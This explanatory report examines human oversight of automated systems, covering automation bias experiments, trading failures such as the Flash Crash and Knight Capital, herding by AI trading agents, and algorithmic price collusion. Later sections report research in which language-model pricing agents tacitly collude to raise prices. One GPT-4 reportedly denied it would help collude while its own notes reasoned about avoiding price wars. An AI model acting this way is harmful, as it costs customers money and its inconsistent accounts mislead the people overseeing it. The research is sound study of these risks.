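The EDPS considers many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions too optimistic. Two opposite tendencies can undermine these assumptions. People may accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is called automation bias, or reject its advice even when it is better than their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion. Experiments have found both, and some people show signs of each in the same task.

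For a field experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. Harvard D3 reports that recruiters given a lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. This is consistent with Bastani and Cachon's example of a manager who prefers a worse system, although recruiters may also have followed the better AI more often because it deserved more trust.

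*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) measured effort more directly. In its experiment, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of winning $20. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

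Participants looked less carefully when the AI gave a confident answer, but this did surprisingly little harm to their accuracy. A bigger problem was that they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They also overruled the AI too often. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it.

In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the work. When people made every decision and could see the AI's estimate, they got 72.3% right, while the AI alone would have got 73.3%. The best arrangement, which got 74.9% right, let the AI decide wherever its estimate was below 33% or above 69% and gave people the remaining statements. Showing people the AI's estimate for those statements made almost no difference.

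The AI in these experiments was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web access, it got 86.4% of statements right on its own. The predicted accuracy is 83.0% if people make every final decision with its help, and 86.7% if they decide only the 13.9% of statements for which its estimate was in the middle range. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's, but they still seriously challenge the idea that a final human decision makes a process more accurate.

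The participants were amateurs, however, and every mistake counted the same. A bank may care much more about a few large mistakes than about its average accuracy. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova summarise their experiment, which is discouraging on this point. In 2021, 292 students at the Swiss university ETH predicted other people's maths test results from short profiles. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and some could adjust it.

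Students were less likely to correct estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to change the estimate by less. Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, although the drop was not statistically significant for the statistical model's estimates. Students who could make adjustments were still more confident in their predictions and more willing to use the model in the first place. The students may not have known enough to tell a large error from a small one. If so, the problem was a lack of competence, and paying them more to be attentive would not fix it.

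Professionals did not do much better in a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

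About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans, and the rest had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning evidently gave little protection. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They tended to favour women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

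Yet they didn't follow either AI closely. When the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following it. Their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant influenced their choices as strongly with AI as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the choices of people who mostly ignored the AI's advice still reflected some of its discrimination. An experiment at the University of Washington also found that people's hiring choices reflected an AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test for unconscious bias.

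In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre study, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving human overseers data on their performance and monitoring the results of the whole process instead of relying on individual reviewers.

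An employer who simply tells reviewers to intervene more often could make decisions worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models how a person combines an AI's advice with their own information. Some distrust can protect accuracy, because people may treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when it relies on the same facts they do. Depending on the AI's quality, the employer should withhold its advice if it is weak, show the advice if it is moderately good, and let the AI decide if it is strong.

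It also helps to send people the cases in which the AI is most likely to be wrong. Bastani and Cachon advise organisations to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If a bank's reviewers see only applications on which the software errs 40% of the time, a reward of 1.25 per correct output is enough to hold effort at 0.5. But those reviewers would not see the application of the baker whose loan the software confidently refused because of a one-off tax bill. To catch such cases, the bank also has to give its reviewers a random sample of the confident decisions, which they have the least reason to check carefully.

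### Where future reviewers learn the work

A reviewer has to know the work well enough to notice a mistake. Most loan officers learned by handling routine applications, which software now handles. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, a person's experience changes according to this equation:

change in experience = δ × study^γ × practice^(1−γ) − d × experience

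Here δ is the speed of learning, d is the rate at which experience fades or becomes outdated, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the importance of study relative to practice. Because study and practice multiply each other, a trainee who never practises gains nothing from study. If the two matter equally (γ = 0.5), a trainee who loses three-quarters of their practice gains experience half as fast. Simulated cases can replace real practice, but if an hour of simulation teaches as much as half an hour of real work, the trainee needs twice as many hours.

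Trainees are paid for doing routine work, but somebody has to pay for simulated training. A bank may also lose the junior reviewers it trains to a rival, so each bank would rather hire people others have trained. Hiring fewer juniors saves on salaries immediately, while the shortage of experienced reviewers appears only years later. Catalini and colleagues think AI could also remedy this shortage by generating realistic practice cases suited to each trainee.

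Experienced reviewers help train the software that replaces them, because each decision they correct becomes an example it can learn from. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". It also contributes to the contracting paradox, because as the software learns to avoid mistakes, they become rarer and reviewers have less reason to look for them.

The equation is a theory, and direct measurements of lost skill are scarce. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that tested whether clinicians performed worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared the doctors' colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443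 in total. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The 95% confidence interval for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study was not randomised, and different patients or seasonal changes could account for some or all of the fall. The study is early evidence that even experts can lose some skill within months.

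Beginners may respond differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. Still, trainees could plausibly learn well from an AI that immediately marks a growth they have overlooked. A junior loan officer gets no such help from software that only refuses an application.

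### Using AI to check AI

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but it may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Catalini and colleagues warn that training AI systems on other systems' output could make this worse, as errors accumulate from one system to the next.

AI reviewers can also check too little. Lijo had one check the figures in short business briefs, drafted by another AI, against companies' filings to the US securities regulator. The instructions stated the cost of checking and the cost of missing an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it switched abruptly from checking nothing to checking everything as the rate rose. When Lijo gave it one-tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

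This experiment tested one model under instructions that discouraged checking. A firm could order its AI reviewer to check every figure and confirm from the logs that it had done so. Lack of effort is therefore much easier to correct in an AI reviewer than in a person.

Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. A firm can plant errors to measure how often its AI reviewer misses them, but it can only plant kinds that somebody has already noticed. A second AI reviewer helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, the figure stays at 10%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* similarly argues that training an AI to supply what a person lacks can improve their joint accuracy even if the AI itself gets no better. By the same reasoning,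 a bank should choose an AI reviewer that uses different information from its lending software. One that read several years of the baker's tax records might recognise the large bill as a one-off.

An AI reviewer also makes it harder for any person who checks after it to stay attentive. If the lending software is wrong in 1% of cases and the AI reviewer catches 90% of these mistakes, the person faces an error rate of 0.1%, and the reward needed to hold their effort at 0.5 rises from 50 to 500. The bank could show people only the files on which the two AI systems disagree. People would then find mistakes often enough to stay alert, but would never see a mistake that both systems had made. To find those, the bank would have to give people a random sample of the files on which the systems agree, and plant enough errors in the sample to make careful reading worthwhile.

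## How faults in automated markets outrun the people watching

A faulty trading program can send thousands of orders while people are still working out what is wrong, and each trade moves the prices that other firms' programs react to. Even attentive people with a strong interest in stopping the fault may act too late, whereas a bank can reverse a wrongly refused loan the next day.

### Complex interaction and tight coupling

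The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve at the plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only whether the signal to close the valve had been sent, not whether it had closed. The operators believed the valve was shut and reduced the emergency cooling that the reactor needed.

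Perrow argued that accidents like this are bound to happen in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, where parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where each step triggers the next automatically and there is no spare time or stock to absorb a mistake, so a fault spreads before anyone can act.

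Operators can manage a system that is only complex or only tightly coupled, but when a system is both, they have to respond at once to something they don't understand. A university is complex, since a change to one course can upset another department's timetable, but its staff have weeks to sort the problem out. A dam is tightly coupled, since nobody can get the water back once it escapes, but engineers know the main ways a dam can fail and can prepare for them.

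Managers of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled also face a dilemma. The people on the spot need freedom to improvise, because complex interactions produce faults that no rulebook covers, but they also need drilled responses, because tight coupling leaves no time to improvise. Adding safety devices may not help, since each is another part that can interact with the rest, as the indicator light did at Three Mile Island.

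Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had run dangerous, tightly coupled operations for years with few serious accidents. They credited this record to constant training, backup systems and a culture in which even junior staff could raise the alarm. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because an investigator can describe the interactions behind almost any accident as complex. Two well-documented failures in US markets show how far the theory applies to trading software.

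### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The main official account of the Flash Crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and trade electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

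Prices had been unusually volatile that day, and liquidity was already thin. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it finished the whole sale in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

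High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They make small profits on many trades and avoid holding much at once. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. They found that the high-frequency traders and the slower firms in a similar business never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

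The high-frequency traders therefore began to resell, often to each other. According to the CFTC and SEC, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, about half of all trading in that period, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Volume was high because traders kept reselling the same contracts, but few participants wanted to keep them.

The fund's program reacted only to volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then traded contracts with one another until volume reached 80,000, the program would try to sell 7,200, even though no new investor had arrived to buy them. Volume per minute during the Flash Crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. Meanwhile, other firms bought the cheap E-minis and sold shares in the companies in the index, which spread the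 fall to the stock market.

At 2:45:28, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had dropped 5.1% in thirteen and a half minutes, and the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At that moment the exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This safeguard protects against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. In 2010 it allowed the E-mini a range of six index points, or roughly half a percent.

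During the five seconds, traders could place, change and cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it does at the start of each day. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb, gaining 6.4% in 23 minutes. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the program stopping. The pause probably gave buyers time to place orders without faster firms immediately trading against them. A single episode can't prove this, because the low price might have attracted buyers anyway.

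The pause covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

Investigators have disagreed about who was to blame. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These firms often buy the last contracts on offer at a price just before the price moves, which costs slower traders money. On a calm day this speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds, but in a falling market it can deepen the fall. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

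The published version of the study reports that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices collapsed. This finding matters more for oversight, because a person watching one of their programs would have seen it trade as it did on any other day.

Information was the most clearly missing of the five conditions for meaningful oversight. The fund's staff had thirteen minutes and could presumably have cancelled the order. But the exchange did not publish who was trading, so they could not tell that much of the volume came from a few firms trading contracts with each other. In the last 15 seconds, people also had too little time to intervene. The exchange could act only because people had decided in advance when its software should stop trading, which is a form of control over the loop.

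### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error in its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. A counter tracked whether Power Peg had bought or sold enough shares to fill the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

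In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace an old program, Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers, but not the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. On the eighth server, an order meant for the new program would start Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

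Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that normally held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise an alarm, so a person had to know the limit to see that Knight had exceeded it. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the trades had come from.

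Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Power Peg was still present on those servers, so those seven began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then the old code had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got a worse price than they should have and some got a better one.

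Knight's staff lacked information in a form they could use. They also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so it may have been unclear who had the authority to do it. They had an incentive to intervene, since their own firm was losing the money. Time was not the main problem, because the first warning came almost an hour and a half before the market opened.

The SEC believes that simple precautions, such as having a second technician check the servers, could have prevented the failure. That fits the optimistic view of the Berkeley researchers. Perrow might have answered that a precaution is easy to name once the fault is known, and that the next fault will arise in a different way. Knight's history partly supports both sides. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that problem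 but did not ask more broadly whether its systems could send wrong orders.

A firm can limit its losses without foreseeing the fault. Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $148 million a minute. If the positions grew steadily, an automatic stop at $500 million would have ended the trading in under four minutes, whatever the cause. Knight had no such stop for the firm as a whole. It later paid $12 million to settle the charge that its controls were inadequate (SEC, 2013).

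### Do AI traders act alike?

The programs in both cases followed fixed rules. Firms are now experimenting with trading agents that can interpret news and form a strategy. These agents are built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Many firms may end up using the same few models, so regulators worry about herding, in which many participants take the same action at once because they copy each other or reason alike. Researchers have tested these two causes separately.

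In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the Federal Reserve System, studied copying among traders. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals, this time giving much the same instructions to four language models. In the experiment, each trader receives a private but unreliable clue about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little, and can see what earlier traders did.

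The models made rational decisions, meaning ones based on their own clue, 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. The professionals did so 46% to 51% of the time. The models disregarded their clue because of what others had done in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the trend.

Ignoring other traders can be a mistake. Suppose each investor's clue is right 70% of the time, and an asset is equally likely to be good or bad. Two investors get good news and buy. A third gets bad news, which cancels out one of the good clues, so the asset is still 70% likely to be good. If the price hasn't changed, the third investor should buy as well. Everyone after that is in the same position and should also buy, whatever their own clue suggests.

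A thousand purchases may then rest on two people's information. If the asset is bad, the first two clues will both be wrong 9% of the time, and in those cases the whole crowd will follow them. In a real market the price usually rises as people buy, which makes copying less attractive but does not always prevent it.

When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models did copy others when copying was profitable, though they remained reluctant. The guidance stands in for the tuning that a trading firm would probably do before using such a model. The unguided results may therefore understate how much the agents used by competing firms would copy others.

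The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. They did well when green stood for good news and red for bad, but made very few rational decisions when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours. All four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently. Hansen and Lee stress that they studied individual decisions, not a realistic market.

Agents can also make the same mistake without copying anyone, if they interpret news in the same way. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading situations. They estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and subtracted that response. They then checked whether what remained, such as a reaction to recent trends or analysts' opinions, was similar across models.

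If these remaining reactions are independent, they cancel out in a large crowd. If they are correlated, they don't. With N traders, an average correlation ρ and a variance σ² for each trader's reaction, the variance of the average reaction is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of traders grows, and the second stays the same. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. If a hundred traders reacted independently, the variance of their average reaction would be only 0.0002. With the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured, it is 0.0101, and adding more traders hardly reduces it.

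The correlation was higher between more capable models, as measured by general tests rather than trading skill. It did not differ significantly between models from the same company and models from different companies, so a regulator could not rely on firms using different suppliers to reduce it. The evidence is weaker than the 21 pairs suggest, because they come from only seven models and each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent. A more capable model might also have smaller stray reactions, so the danger increases with capability only if the correlation grows faster than the reactions shrink.

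Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The other traders bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as more of them took part. Their agreement helped here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

In another version, all the models also received eight comments each round claiming that the published estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. The price now strayed further from the true value as more models joined, and the average error reached five to seven times its baseline level when all the traders were AIs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

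This was a harsh test. The comments were unanimous, never stopped, and told the models to trade on the lower estimate. In each simulation, all the AI traders used the same model. The random traders could not be fooled because they ignored all information. Human traders might have believed the comments too, but the simulations included none. A real market would also contain investors who profit by buying what misled agents sell too cheaply. The result shows that a model can pass every test its own firm runs and still cause trouble as one of many traders, but not how likely that is.

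*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes a simulated market in which all the traders were AI agents. The agents traded more when they disagreed more, as theories of human markets predict, but they acted on their stated expectations more directly than people do. If agents in real markets behave this way, a shared change of opinion could affect the market faster, with less of the hesitation that spreads out human reactions. The simulation also suggests that adjusting the agents in line with findings about human behaviour could make the market more stable.

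### AI agents in real markets

The evidence that AI agents might herd comes mainly from simulations, because few agents trade independently on a large scale. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the UK financial system, judged in November 2026 that agents still had a limited role in functions on which the whole system depends.

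In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published the month before, 80% of firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set limits. Only 22% had agents with what the survey calls conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. A firm can belong to several of these groups, and the figures are not specific to trading.

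The committee is more worried that, as agents gain authority, they could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one works as its owner intended. For example, if thousands of savers had agents that looked for the best interest rate, the agents might all leave the same bank on the same afternoon. The bank could run short of cash before its managers or the regulator had time to respond.

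Investors using similar strategies can already move markets without AI agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that hedge funds in many government bond markets borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies. Market contacts suggested that some of these funds had helped raise French borrowing costs by cutting their positions, though the effect on other markets was limited. The report also warns that recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups.

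Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, has distinguished between present and future risks. In May 2024 he warned that semi-autonomous "deep trading agents" might amplify shocks (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

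Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that trading firms used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, she thought it unrealistic to rely on a person in the loop for everything an agent does, so the Bank was also considering ways to halt trading across a whole market.

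The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, to learn more about agents before they become common. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will place AI agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how agents interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. In June 2026 the BIS listed the project as ongoing and had no results to report. Regulators would also need to know which firms rely on which models to apply any results to real markets.

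## How pricing software raises prices without an agreement

Pricing software can harm customers while making money for its owner. If the programs at two petrol stations both settle on high prices, each manager sees a good margin and has no incentive to step in, and drivers have no control over either program. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, wanted to stop their faulty software because it was losing the firm's money.

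Sellers who agree to keep prices high are running a cartel, which competition law forbids. But sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement if each expects that a price cut would only start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, authorities look for communication between firms instead of high prices because high prices can have other causes and nobody can observe the pricing rule a manager has in mind. So in most countries, a firm that installs pricing software on its own initiative does not break competition law.

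Authorities have tolerated tacit collusion partly because they thought people could rarely manage it. Software may be better at it because it can watch rivals constantly and respond at once. Suppose two shops each earn €18 a day at a high price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns €24 a day until the rival responds. Both then earn €14 a day for five days before prices recover. If the rival responds after one day, the shop gains €6 from the cut and then loses €20. If the rival takes ten days, the shop gains €60 before losing €20, so the cut is profitable. Fast responses can therefore remove the reason to cut prices, even though they look like fierce competition.

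### Two programs that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) examined whether pricing programs could learn by trial and error to raise prices without an agreement. Two simulated firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices at the same time as the other, and a demand formula determined their sales. Firms that considered only the current period would charge about 1.47, which serves as the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

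The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards. Each program kept a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two firms could have charged in the previous period (15 × 15 = 225) and a column for each price it could charge next. Each of the 3,375 entries was an estimate of present and future profit. After every period, the program updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next period)

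Here α is the weight on new information (0.15 in the main version), and δ is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's (0.95). The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest estimates. They had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, ending each when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

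They measured the result with a profit-gain index:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly. If a firm earns 18, and would earn 10 under competition and 20 under monopoly, the index is (18 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.8. Across a wide range of learning settings, the programs reached 0.7 to 0.9.

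High profits alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both return to the strategies they had learned. In sessions where both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both then raised their prices step by step, in most cases returning to the old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and typically cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profits.

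When the forced cut was small, both programs priced even lower in the next period before prices recovered. That further drop is consistent with punishment, but not with prices simply drifting back to their usual level. Most of the extra profit also disappeared when the programs had no memory of past prices or gave no weight to future profit. The index was 0.64 with three firms and still 0.56 with four.

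### Is the learning too slow or too fragile?

At a typical setting, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle. That is 19 months for a shop that changes its prices every minute, and more than 2,300 years for one that changes them daily. During much of that time, the programs would try random prices at the owner's expense.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms can train programs in simulations first. They tested how well such training carries over by pairing trained programs with new partners. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, so the programs had learned to coordinate mainly with the rival they trained with. The programs then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

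Other learning methods often produce competitive prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them in every pairing, in a market where the cheaper seller wins all the customers. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive price. One method stayed close to the maximum price when paired with itself. Q-learning was not among the seven, and in Calvano and colleagues' experiment it kept the index above 0.77 even when the products were identical. Whether prices rise therefore depends on the learning method, and firms rarely disclose which one they use.

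### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect at German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, and a public body collects their prices. According to Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, software developers say a large majority of their customers let the programs run without human intervention.

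No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

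Simply comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because a station might buy it when its margins were about to rise anyway. The researchers therefore used differences in adoption between brands. A brand's head office may subsidise the software for all its stations, which makes adoption depend less on one station's prospects.

Adopting pricing software raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them adopted it, by almost 40% compared with areas where none had. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, that would add €2 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank. Where all stations had adopted it, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

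This pattern fits tacit collusion better than the alternative that software only helps each station judge demand, since a station without competitors would benefit from that too. But the researchers could not see the programs, and some stations may have changed their habits for other reasons. They also don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same software. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier working paper by Assad put the average increase at 9%, and at 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted the software.

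### Language models as pricing managers

A language model doesn't need a long period of trial and error, because it is already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each copy was given both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

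The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version told the model to avoid actions that undermine profitability, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The other reminded the model that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. This version led to lower prices, but they were still above the competitive level. Its average profit was 28.6, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly, which gives an index of about 0.55. A manager could easily choose between instructions like these without suspecting that the choice affects what customers pay.

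When Fish and colleagues replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the model set higher prices. This suggests that the reasoning about price wars in its notes influenced its decisions and was not just an explanation it gave afterwards. Asking the model would not have warned a seller about this, because GPT-4 replied that it would not help anyone collude.

In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced near-monopoly profits with GPT-4. The index was about 0.43. The newer model colluded less, but its prices were still well above the competitive level.

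Real competitors are less alike than two copies of one model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers one feature at a time, mainly using the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both told to value long-run profit | 22% |
| One values long-run profit, one only immediate profit | 10% |
| One sees less of its rival's price history | 7% |
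| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Differences in goals, data or method weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Instructions about patience don't always affect prices, which hardly changed when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit was preferable to later profit.

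Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm connects the model to the market can matter as much. Models that saw every past price and chose a new one each period kept prices high, even where the cheaper seller won all the customers. Models that received only a summary of their results, and revised their pricing every 25 periods, moved close to the competitive price. Of the changes the researchers tested one at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most. They ran each version only five times, and results varied widely between runs, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

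The version that priced competitively against copies of itself also did well against slower learning programs, earning 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting them. A firm may therefore profit from an agent that lowers prices, as long as its rivals still use older software.

### The airlines' shared fare system

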